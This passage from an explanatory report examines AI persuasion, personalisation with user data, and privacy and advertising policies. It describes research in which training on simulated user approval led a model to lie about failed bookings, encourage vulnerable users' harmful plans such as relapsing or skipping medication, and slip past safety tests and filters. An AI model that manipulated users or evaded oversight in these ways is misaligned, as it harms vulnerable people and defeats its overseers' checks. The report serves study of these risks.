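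In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a gain of about a quarter of a cent. The difference was statistically significant, but the comparison combines posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by people.

GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, but the second changed the human writers, who now wrote for people like themselves and competed for a cash prize. Caffier and colleagues think this better fit between writers and readers explains the gain. They found no significant difference between the effects of personalisation on human and AI posts, so the AI's posts may have benefited too. But participants rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). The second experiment is therefore better evidence that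 personalisation in general can raise donations than that personalisation by an AI does.

A wrong profile clearly hurt GPT-4.5's posts. Participants rated the posts written for the wrong kind of person at 4.55. A system that guesses people's traits from their chats will sometimes get them wrong too.

### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison explains part of the disagreement. GPT-4's messages about NATO moved opinion 4.7 points further when written with a correct profile than with a wrong one, but 2.8 points less than when written with no profile. A researcher who compared only correct and wrong profiles would have concluded that targeting works well. Most of the experiments by Matz and colleagues use that kind of comparison, so their results can be correct without showing that a tailored ad is more persuasive than a good untailored one.

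People's ratings of a message also don't reliably predict its effect on them. In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, 320 participants each saw one version of an iPhone ad and one version of a speech on climate change. They rated messages matched to them as more effective, but weren't willing to pay or donate significantly more. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* used real political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK. How well an ad's text matched a reader's openness to new experiences helped predict how persuasive the reader found it, but the experiments didn't measure whether the ads changed anyone's opinion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) therefore treats people's ratings and a message's effects as separate outcomes. It cites trials in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust without consistently changing what they donated.

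Purchases may leave more room for tailoring than politics does. ChatGPT could promote Rome's nightlife to extraverts and a weekend there without a schedule to people who dislike planning, since Rome offers both and people differ in which they want. On a question such as sanctions against China, the best argument may be much the same for almost everyone, and a profile would then add little. But the gain for sneakers was small and uncertain, so tailoring may not work as well for all purchases. Matz and colleagues think a trip offers more to personalise than a pair of shoes, but two products are too few to test that explanation.

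The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that the null result on political messages was unsurprising because GPT-4 had received simple demographic facts instead of psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that facts such as party and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain them. They agreed that richer data might produce an effect.

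Real campaigns use demographic facts, but in the interview study by Park and colleagues, such facts barely improved predictions of how a person would answer survey questions. A persuader that has only these facts may gain little from them. However, the largest trials gave models much more relevant information, the person's own explanation of their opinion, and personalisation still increased persuasion by less than 1 point.

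Conversation may be part of the reason, because a chatbot without a profile can ask people why they hold a view. That isn't possible in a single message, so a good profile might help more there. The trials of single messages haven't shown this, but they were too small to detect a gain of half a point.

Combining the existing studies can't yet resolve the disagreement. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalised the messages.

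### What the null results leave untested

The models in these trials had a few demographic facts, a personality trait or a short statement of opinion about each person, not months of private conversations. A chatbot with memory may have a record that a user is in debt, has just separated from her husband or follows her sister's advice on everything. The trials of memory by Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute used more of this kind of personal information, but neither tested how well a chatbot could persuade people to buy a product or support a policy.

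The experiments also provide little evidence about exploiting a weakness. Matz and colleagues left out neuroticism, the trait closest to anxiety, because ads for calm people would appeal to anxious people as well. In the political trials, the models used people's opinions and backgrounds, not their illnesses or fears. Using illnesses or fears to sell something would be hard to justify to an ethics committee. But the note about Ana's son is this kind of information, and we can't infer from a 5% gain with political profiles how much it would help a dishonest seller.

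Repeated contact could also change the result. Participants usually read one message or had one conversation on an issue, so the model could not learn from earlier attempts what worked on each person. A company with daily users could try many approaches and record each person's reactions. Personal data would then include the results of past persuasion attempts, which may be more useful than a description of the person.

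Targeting may also work unusually well on some people. Hackenburg and Margetts found that targeted messages were more persuasive to people aged 46 or over than to younger people. But this was one of six such comparisons, so the result may be due to chance.

These comparisons of persuasion with and without personal data are also limited by the age of their models. The newest were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, from early 2025. Later models may be better at inferring what a person is like from a profile and at using it without stereotyping. But they may also be more persuasive without a profile, so the advantage from personal data won't necessarily grow.

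The trials tested whether personal data improves the message, but a campaign can also use it to decide whom to contact. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average chatbot in their trials moved opinions by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with its position. A campaign that knew who disagreed could therefore focus on the people whose opinions move furthest. The difference of almost 6 points is far larger than the 0.43 points from tailoring, although part of it arises because people who already agree have less room to move. People who initially disagreed also might not change their votes, since someone who moves from 20 to 35 out of 100 is still opposed.

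## When training learns which users can be manipulated

In the persuasion trials, researchers told the models which way to push people, and the kettle seller's chatbot had secret instructions from its operator. Training a model on users' approval can produce manipulation without such instructions, because it rewards whatever answers users approve of, and some users approve of answers that harm them.

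### How a small minority can shape a model

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. Ordinary answers win approval from 70% of users. Manipulative answers, which flatter people and encourage whatever they are tempted to do, win approval from 95% of a vulnerable 2% of users, but from only 20% of the rest. The chatbot could behave in three ways:

| Whom it manipulates | Calculation | Average approval |
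|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.20 | 0.215 |
| No one | 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Only vulnerable users | 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.70 | 0.705 |

Training pushes the chatbot towards manipulating only vulnerable users, because that behaviour scores highest. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing which users are vulnerable.

The company would probably not notice either, because average approval rises by only half a percentage point. An A/B test would need about 132,000 ratings per group to detect that increase, by the formula used for the persuasion trials. If the company did detect it, it would see a small improvement in satisfaction.

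Training pressure can be strong even when the average barely changes. Ideal training multiplies an answer's old probability by exp(r/β), separately for each kind of user the model can recognise. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model manipulates people 1% of the time. With vulnerable users, manipulation raises expected approval by 0.25, so its share of answers grows to about 11%. With everyone else, it lowers expected approval by 0.50, so its share falls below 0.01%. These figures would be the same if only 0.2% of users were vulnerable, as long as the training data included enough of them to learn from.

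However, the model has to recognise vulnerable users reliably. Suppose it relies on some cue, and a share q of the people who show the cue are vulnerable. Manipulating them pays only if

0.95q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.70

which means that q must exceed two thirds. Since only one user in 50 is vulnerable, the cue would have to be 98 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. Most of the predictions about individuals described earlier were far weaker than that. A milder kind of manipulation needs less certainty. If it still won over 95% of vulnerable users but also satisfied 60% of the others, it would pay once q passed 29%, and a cue 20 times as common would be enough.

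### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training really produces such behaviour. They used simulated users in four settings:

- In therapy conversations, the user describes a temptation or bad habit, such as gambling, theft or drug use.
- In booking conversations, the user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see the error message.
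- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication. Simulated users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- In political conversations, the user asks a question that hints at their own ideology.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held conversations of one or two turns with another language model, which played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and started the next round with the updated model. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), resembles DPO but uses answers individually labelled good or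 bad instead of pairs, so it suits the thumbs ratings that companies collect.

In the first experiments, harmful answers could get good feedback from every user. The model learned to give such answers within a few rounds of training in every setting. It praised a pharmacist with a lottery addiction for planning to steal and sell medicines. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and it agreed with political views however extreme. When a booking failed, it reported success, talked the user out of the booking or carried on as if nothing had happened.

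Some of these behaviours spread to other settings. A model trained only on advice conversations also lied about bookings. Simulated users rated its booking conversations 7.7 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for the original model.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. These users rewarded the chatbot for supporting their harmful plans, while the others rewarded it for discouraging such plans. The chatbot also received notes about each user, like those a memory feature would supply. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot's advice, and the others as independent.

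Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans and behave appropriately with everyone else. In one comparison, a restaurant owner says he has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and asks for help with his anger. When the notes describe him as open to feedback, the model suggests exploring the causes of his anger. When they describe him as considering the chatbot infallible, it blames his staff and family and tells him to shout more.

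The simulated users' ratings follow the same pattern as the invented example. The last column weights the two groups 2 to 98.

| Therapy model | Rating by vulnerable users | Rating by other users | Average if 2% are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained on vulnerable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% vulnerable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

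Almost nine tenths of the rise in ratings from 6.74 to 7.13 came from ordinary users. A company would therefore have seen a real improvement for most people, which would have hidden the harm to a few. Vulnerable users' ratings rose only about half as much as with the model trained on those users alone, so the manipulation may have been less extreme or less consistent.

Calling people gullible in the notes is an unusually strong cue, so Williams and colleagues also tried others. In one test, vulnerable users liked red and the rest liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and learned this faster than it had from the notes about gullibility. It needed only a trait that correlated with approval of harmful answers, not an understanding of vulnerability. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

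Two harder tests included no notes, and the users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all. The model could still learn from how people replied to its first answer, but it made more mistakes. It gave harmful answers to 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

Half of the users in these tests were vulnerable, which makes the results less worrying than they look. With that share in the invented example, a cue would have to be twice as common among vulnerable users as among others for training to favour manipulation, instead of 98 times as common. The experiment in which 2% of users were vulnerable used the notes about gullibility, which are a strong cue. The results therefore show that a model can find a rare group through a strong cue or a large group through a weak one, but not that it can find a rare group through a weak cue.

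### Reasons the model gave

The researchers also took a therapy model trained on users of whom 10% were vulnerable and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering, which it hadn't done in training. One user, Pedro, was trying to stay off methamphetamine but feared losing his job because he was exhausted. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote that he needed the drug to keep his job and that it would not mention the drug's harms. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it wrote that it would warn him about relapsing.

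The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. One extreme test used notes in which thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, yet the model advised against taking it in only one of 20 answers. In rare cases, the model openly described exploiting the user's weaknesses in its reasoning.

Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, psychologists' term for building a case for a conclusion one already favours. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that it can also arise in standard reinforcement learning when a model's instructions conflict with what its training rewarded.

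The model's written reasoning is weak evidence that it intended to manipulate anyone, because such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and the prompt repeatedly pressed the model to explain its motives. But the reasoning does suggest that a safety monitor looking for stated bad intentions would mostly find expressions of concern for the user.

### Why standard tests missed it

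The researchers tested their models for sycophancy with two public tests and for toxicity with one. Higher scores are worse on all three. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution depends on whether the user likes it or wrote it. The toxicity test checks for abusive language when the model completes unfinished sentences.

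| Model | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The therapy model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model on the tests. The tests contain no notes about a dependent user, so they don't trigger the harmful behaviour. They measure abusive replies and agreement with the user's opinions, so they also don't detect false reports of successful bookings. The booking model's scores didn't change at all.

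Reading real conversations would work better, but a reviewer who read 50 at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious answers from the conversations used in training, but usually only the developer can do this. *CogManip* (2026) has since introduced a benchmark for manipulation over several turns. It also uses a language model in place of the human, to avoid exposing real people to harm.

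### Remedies that made it subtler

The simplest remedy was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. The researchers used examples from HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets of judgements about helpful and harmless answers. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training material. But it did lower the test scores to below those of the original model, and lower is better on these tests. A company relying on them would have concluded that its model had become safer.

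The second remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations chosen for training and removed those it classified as harmful. The researchers tried giving it either a general instruction, a long list of principles or a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they kept the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

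In the therapy and political settings, filtering with GPT-4o-mini removed most of the seriously harmful examples, but the model still learned to produce harmful answers from the borderline ones that remained. If a slightly more indulgent answer always earns a better rating, a model can learn to be indulgent in general and become more indulgent than any example it has seen. A filter that judges each conversation separately can't detect this trend.

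In the booking and advice settings, GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise the manipulation, even though it could see the booking errors and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. The veto stopped the model being trained from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. When one user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about the subtitles, the model agreed that they could be tiring and suggested trying a short film first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. The user would eventually have discovered a false booking, but might never have questioned this advice.

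In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this to a game of whack-a-mole: as long as training rewards manipulation, removing one form makes room for another. A listener asked whether a company could identify vulnerable users and leave their ratings out of training. Carroll thought this might be possible, since the model's reasoning sometimes mentions the traits it responds to. But leaving out those ratings wouldn't help with weaknesses that everyone shares, such as being unable to see whether a booking went through.

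Another option is to rely on paid annotators. The model usually has no information about them, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. In the invented example, a model that couldn't tell users apart would score 0.215 if it manipulated them and 0.700 if it didn't. Hiding stored notes from the model during training on approval might have a similar effect, although people also reveal a lot in conversation.

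### From the simulation to real products

The main objection to the study is that its users followed a script. The prompt for some vulnerable users said that they "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment can therefore show that a model will learn in training to find and exploit such people if they exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, and that real people do enjoy validation, overlook delayed harm and miss what a chatbot does out of sight. Anthropic's data partly support this reply, since users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations in which Claude might have disempowered them. But the data don't show whether the users who approved shared any trait that a model could recognise.

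The booking setting also made it easier for the model to discover deception. Its instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless it told them. But the instructions also prohibited it from giving ticket details without a successful search, and it learned to give them anyway.

It is also unclear whether these results apply to today's leading chatbots, which are far larger than Llama-3-8B. The researchers found the same kinds of harm in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, but the largest of these has only 27 billion parameters. A more capable model might be better at spotting vulnerable users, but its safety training might also make manipulative answers so rare that it never produces one for the simulated user to reward.

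Approval was also the only reward in the main experiments, whereas Meta and OpenAI combined it with other rewards when they trained on hearts and thumbs ratings. If approval counts for a tenth of the total reward, the gain from manipulating a vulnerable user shrinks from 0.25 to 0.025. If a safety reward makes up the other nine tenths and takes off a full point whenever it detects manipulation, it needs to detect only about 3% of cases to cancel that gain. But if it never detects a subtle form of manipulation, such as discouraging a booking, it gives no protection against that form.

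In an earlier version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that training separate weights for each user would probably strengthen the effects. They also point out that people could deliberately or accidentally use feedback to teach a model harmful behaviour that appears only with their own profile. This would resemble a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* supports the concern that feedback can teach a model harmful behaviour, although it changed the model's answers for everyone.

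Evidence from real people is indirect. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human judgements led models to mislead the people judging them. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That could be a coincidence, because most companies disclose little about their training and companion apps may attract more vulnerable people.

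*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which people took advice from GPT-4o while it pursued a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the advisers as helpful. The training loop depends on people's ratings failing to penalise manipulation, and the experiment is good evidence that this can happen. But the researchers gave GPT-4o its objective, so the experiment doesn't show that training on ratings would produce one.

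The direct test would be to train a model on real users' approval over several rounds and check whether it starts to treat vulnerable people differently. Williams and colleagues considered this too expensive and ethically problematic. A company that already trains on its users' ratings could run the check without creating new risk, by giving old and new versions of its model the same requests with different notes about the user.

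### Systems that change what users want

In these experiments, the model exploited what the simulated users already wanted. A system trained to maximise reward over a longer period could also do so by changing what people want. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm.

Researchers had already studied this possibility in recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos to show people. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) used a simulation to show that a standard learning algorithm could learn to shift users' preferences through its recommendations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presented a way to measure such shifts.

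They describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and the item the user chooses as another list, x_t. Engagement is u_t · x_t, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. An induced preference shift is the path that a user's preferences take while they use a particular recommender, π. To judge whether the shift is suspicious, the researchers compare this path with one they consider safe:

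D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t(π) − x_t · u_t(safe) ]

E is the expected value, and Σ sums over the time steps. The safe path can be the user's original preferences. People's tastes also change on their own, so another choice is the path their preferences would have followed if the recommender had shown them items at random.

Suppose Ana's interest in cooking videos starts at 0.9 and her interest in angry political ones at 0.2. After months of recommendations, they are 0.3 and 1.0. When she watches a purely political video, her engagement is 1.0 by her current preferences but 0.2 by her original ones, so the video adds 0.8 to D. A company that measures only engagement would record 1.0 and consider the recommender a success.

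Carroll and colleagues then compared recommenders on simulated users. They trained one kind for immediate engagement and another for engagement over time. They also trained a long-term version whose reward included how well its choices suited the two safe paths.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By original preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
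| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with safe paths in the reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Aiming for long-term engagement raised engagement by 31%, but judged by their original preferences, users would have got nothing from what they chose. The recommender that aimed only for immediate engagement also shifted people's preferences, though less. Including the safe paths largely prevented the shift, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unrestricted system.

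The researchers deliberately built a simulation in which changing users' preferences would increase engagement. Users became more predictable, and so easier to engage, when their preferences moved towards certain points. The results therefore don't show how often real recommenders change preferences. The safe paths are also only rough guides, since people may welcome a new interest they discover through a recommendation.

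The same incentive could affect chatbots if companies give long-term satisfaction more weight in training, as OpenAI planned to do after the GPT-4o update. A chatbot could then earn a higher reward by making its users easier to satisfy.

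## Limits on collecting and using personal conversations

A company can protect its users' privacy and still manipulate them. Limiting who can find out about Ana's son protects her privacy, but a chatbot could manipulate her whether or not it knows about him. Most existing limits on personal conversations protect privacy. The few that restrict how a company may use what it knows matter more for preventing manipulation.

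### Taking people out of the training data

The simplest safeguard is to delete names, addresses and account numbers before training. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes automated tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. Filtering makes a model less likely to repeat a user's phone number to a stranger, but it can't remove everything that identifies the user. After Zaman and Garimella filtered out stated personal details, a model could still infer the correct country for 81% of users.

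Developers can also replace real conversations with invented ones. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users whose hidden mental state, including values, moods, unresolved goals and trust in the assistant, changed during the conversation. An "Oracle" assistant could see this state while writing its replies. The researchers then trained other models to imitate those replies without seeing the state, so the models had to learn to help people who only partly expressed their needs.

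This training raised the scores of three small models by 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points on a test of whether answers follow a user's preferences. Results on reasoning about other people's beliefs were mixed, and one of the three models got worse on both tasks of one benchmark. The comparison was with the same models before training, so it doesn't show that invented conversations work as well as real ones.

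Training on invented conversations clearly helps privacy, because no customer's chats need to enter the training data. It does nothing to prevent manipulation and might make it easier, because a model that has learned to infer users' unspoken worries can use that skill to sell them products as well as to comfort them.

### Differential privacy

Removing details offers no guarantee, since nobody knows in advance which remaining facts will identify someone. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits the influence of a person's data instead. It requires that adding or removing any one person's data never changes the probability of any outcome of training by more than a factor of e^ε:

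P(outcome with Ana's data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without Ana's data)

The same inequality must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε at 1, the factor is about 2.72. Suppose a model trained without Ana's chats had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing her son's illness in reply to some question. Training on her chats could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. Someone who thinks it equally likely that her chats were or weren't in the training data could become at most 73% sure by studying the model.

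To achieve this, engineers calculate how each person's data would change the model's weights and shrink any change that exceeds a fixed limit. They add up the changes and mix in enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. The guarantee usually includes a second number, δ, a tiny allowance for cases in which the factor doesn't hold.

The guarantee has to cover everything a user has written, because the factors multiply if it covers only single messages. If Ana mentions her son's illness in ten messages, each protected with ε at 1, together they could change a probability by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The one-in-a-million chance could then rise to 2.2%. Engineers avoid this by combining all of Ana's messages before they apply the limit and the noise.

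Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, using differential privacy with ε of at most 2. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person, so it protects a fact that appears in one document better than a worry that someone returns to for months. Google found the model about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

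People can connect Gemini, Google's chatbot, to other apps, which may hold years of email and photos. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, the company reduces personal information in the resulting interactions or applies techniques like differential privacy before training on them. Only differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee, and this wording doesn't commit Google to using it. On the same page, Google advises people not to connect apps containing confidential information that they wouldn't want used for training.

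### What a private model can still learn

Differential privacy hides individuals but preserves patterns that many people share, which can include a liking for flattery. Suppose a million users each choose once between a flattering answer and a frank one, and 600,000 choose the flattering one. With the privacy parameter ε set to 1, a company can protect each user's choice by adding random noise to the total. The noise would typically change the total by about one, and by more than ten less than once in 20,000 attempts, so the company would still learn that 60% of users prefer flattery.

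As with the small majority for long answers, training under a weak penalty could turn this 60% into near-constant flattery. The resulting model would be as private as the noisy total, because training doesn't use the individual votes again.

Even perfect privacy would not stop models from learning to agree with users. A company could ignore its users' data and train only on the choices of paid annotators, but the annotators for the HH-RLHF dataset also favoured the more agreeable answer.

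Differential privacy in training also wouldn't protect a vulnerable minority. Two per cent of a million users is 20,000 people, so noise of a few votes wouldn't hide what they approve of. The model could still learn that people who seem dependent on it reward bad advice, then recognise Ana as one of them from her memory notes, because differential privacy in training doesn't restrict what the model reads when it answers her.

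*LLM Hypnosis* showed that a single user's feedback could change a model's answers for everyone. Privacy protection that covers all of a user's data together helps against this kind of manipulation by limiting how much one person's feedback can affect the model, although an attacker with thousands of accounts would count as thousands of people.

### What users can see, edit and delete

Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that a company can usually search, correct and erase the memories it stores about a user, unlike what a model has learned in training. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from their history at once and from its storage systems within 30 days, and won't use it to train future models. But according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the data stays in models that have already been trained and in training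 runs that are under way.

Deleting a stored fact can also take several steps. To remove the note about her son from ChatGPT, Ana would have to delete the saved memory and the chat in which she mentioned him, then check her memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" only reduces future references and leaves the source in place. If she switches memory off but keeps her chats, ChatGPT may create new memories from them when she switches it back on. Meta warns that its chatbot may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has discussed it recently.

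Memory settings can reduce manipulation as well as protect privacy, since a chatbot can't exploit a note it doesn't have. They also offer the kind of control that PRISM-X participants preferred. But OpenAI's summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can draw on, and a list of facts doesn't show Ana how the chatbot will use them. Switching memory off also doesn't change the model's general tendencies. In the stress test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of the inappropriate agreement occurred even without a profile.

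A stricter limit is to keep the profile and the model on the user's device, as in the systems of Xuan and Kongsilp. The company then never receives the conversations, so it can't leak them, sell them or use them to choose ads. If the device sends back updates for a shared model, those updates can also reveal personal information unless the company adds a safeguard such as differential privacy. The model could still flatter the user, and outside reviewers would have no conversations to check for it.

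### Company practice in late 2026

The table below shows four companies' rules for personal accounts, which differ more on advertising than on training. Business accounts usually have stricter rules.

| Company | Trains on chats | How long it keeps chats | Uses chats to choose ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes, on the Free and Go plans |
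| Anthropic | If the user allows it, with a choice at sign-up | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years in de-identified form if used for training | No ads |
| Google | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | No |
| Meta | Yes; people in the EU and UK can object | Users can delete their prompts; its memory help page gives no fixed period | Yes, in most regions |

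OpenAI can keep a deleted chat if the chat has been separated from the user's account, or if the company needs it for security or legal reasons. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its systems flag them as violating its usage policy, and keeps feedback for five years.

In March 2025, Google had the activity setting on by default for adults. With it off, Google still stores chats for 72 hours, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. If the user then submits feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats and may use them for training. Even with the setting off, Google can still make anonymised data from chats to improve its services.

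Meta also uses information from outside a user's own conversations with its chatbot. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) explains that Instagram extended its privacy policy in December 2025 to cover what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. In June 2026, Meta announced that it would use people's activity on other businesses' apps and websites to help personalise its chatbot's answers. According to *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026), users can switch off this personalisation, but that doesn't stop Meta from collecting the data.

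### Ads chosen from conversations

Advertising gives a company a reason to use what it knows about someone's weaknesses. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. Its system chooses ads using the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, can also use past chats and memory. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that advertisers never see chats and can't influence answers, and that ads appear separately with a clear label. Users can turn personalisation off, and they can avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting lower limits on the free one.

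Keeping chats from advertisers protects privacy but doesn't prevent targeting, because OpenAI itself chooses the ads. Separating ads from answers does more to prevent manipulation, because it rules out sales pitches hidden in the chatbot's advice, like the kettle seller's in Ana's case.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* also target exploitation directly, by excluding ads from conversations that show emotional dependence on ChatGPT, grief, loneliness, serious money problems or a sensitive health condition in the user's family. Ana would therefore see no ads while discussing her son's illness. But the rule depends on the conversation in which an ad would appear, so it doesn't by itself prevent the system from using a remembered worry to choose an ad when she later asks about kettles. To apply the rule, OpenAI also needs software that can recognise vulnerable people, and a manipulative system would need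 the same ability.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and other content they see, so someone who chats about hiking may see ads for boots (Meta, 2025). It doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation or a few other subjects to choose ads. The announcement doesn't extend this exclusion to posts and videos, which can also play on someone's fears. Users can adjust which ads they see, but they can't opt out of having their chats used to choose ads, according to Nusca (2025), in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*.

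Google doesn't use Gemini chats for ads and promises to tell users clearly if that changes. Claude remains free of ads, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* of July 2026. These policies remove one commercial reason to manipulate users, but the companies still benefit if people like the answers and come back.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold for this ability if, through its interactions with people, it could systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

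This threshold concerns misuse, such as a campaign that uses a model to deceive many people. A therapy chatbot that gives harmful advice to a few dependent users has no malicious operator and might be no more persuasive than other models, so it could do serious harm while staying below the threshold.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The 2023 version had included persuasion among four categories of risk that OpenAI tracked for each leading model, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o as a medium risk in that category. OpenAI decided to address persuasion instead through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

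Nine days later, OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users. The old category probably wouldn't have stopped the release, because it was meant to measure how well a model could change people's minds, and the updated model mostly told people they were already right.

OpenAI still has to consider manipulation under the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with EU rules on the most powerful models. Every signatory must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which explicitly covers personalised targeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Like Google's threshold, the code deals mainly with manipulation of large populations and high-stakes decisions.

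### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people more control over profiles of them than over training on their data. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal characteristics, for example by predicting someone's health, interests or behaviour. A chatbot's memory can easily meet this definition. The GDPR requires stored details to be accurate and lets people have wrong ones corrected. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. If the system records that the user can now eat gluten, it has stored an inaccurate inference about their health.

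People can refuse profiling for direct marketing without giving a reason. They also have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, though that right has exceptions. An automatic loan refusal would usually count as such a decision, but a chatbot's advice about a kettle almost certainly wouldn't.

Companies can train on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary, and the individual's interests don't outweigh theirs. Google relies on this basis to train on Gemini chats in the EU, so users who don't want their chats used have to object. For its Memory feature, Google relies on consent, which users can withdraw. Health data and other sensitive categories need an additional justification, which is hard to arrange when users mention an illness in an ordinary chat.

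The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in *Opinion 28/2024* that a trained model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Differential privacy could help a company show this.

In October 2026, EU and UK users described how they had exercised their right to object to AI training and got Meta's approval. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, Cole (2026) reports seeing the options for objecting when connecting through London, but not from the US.

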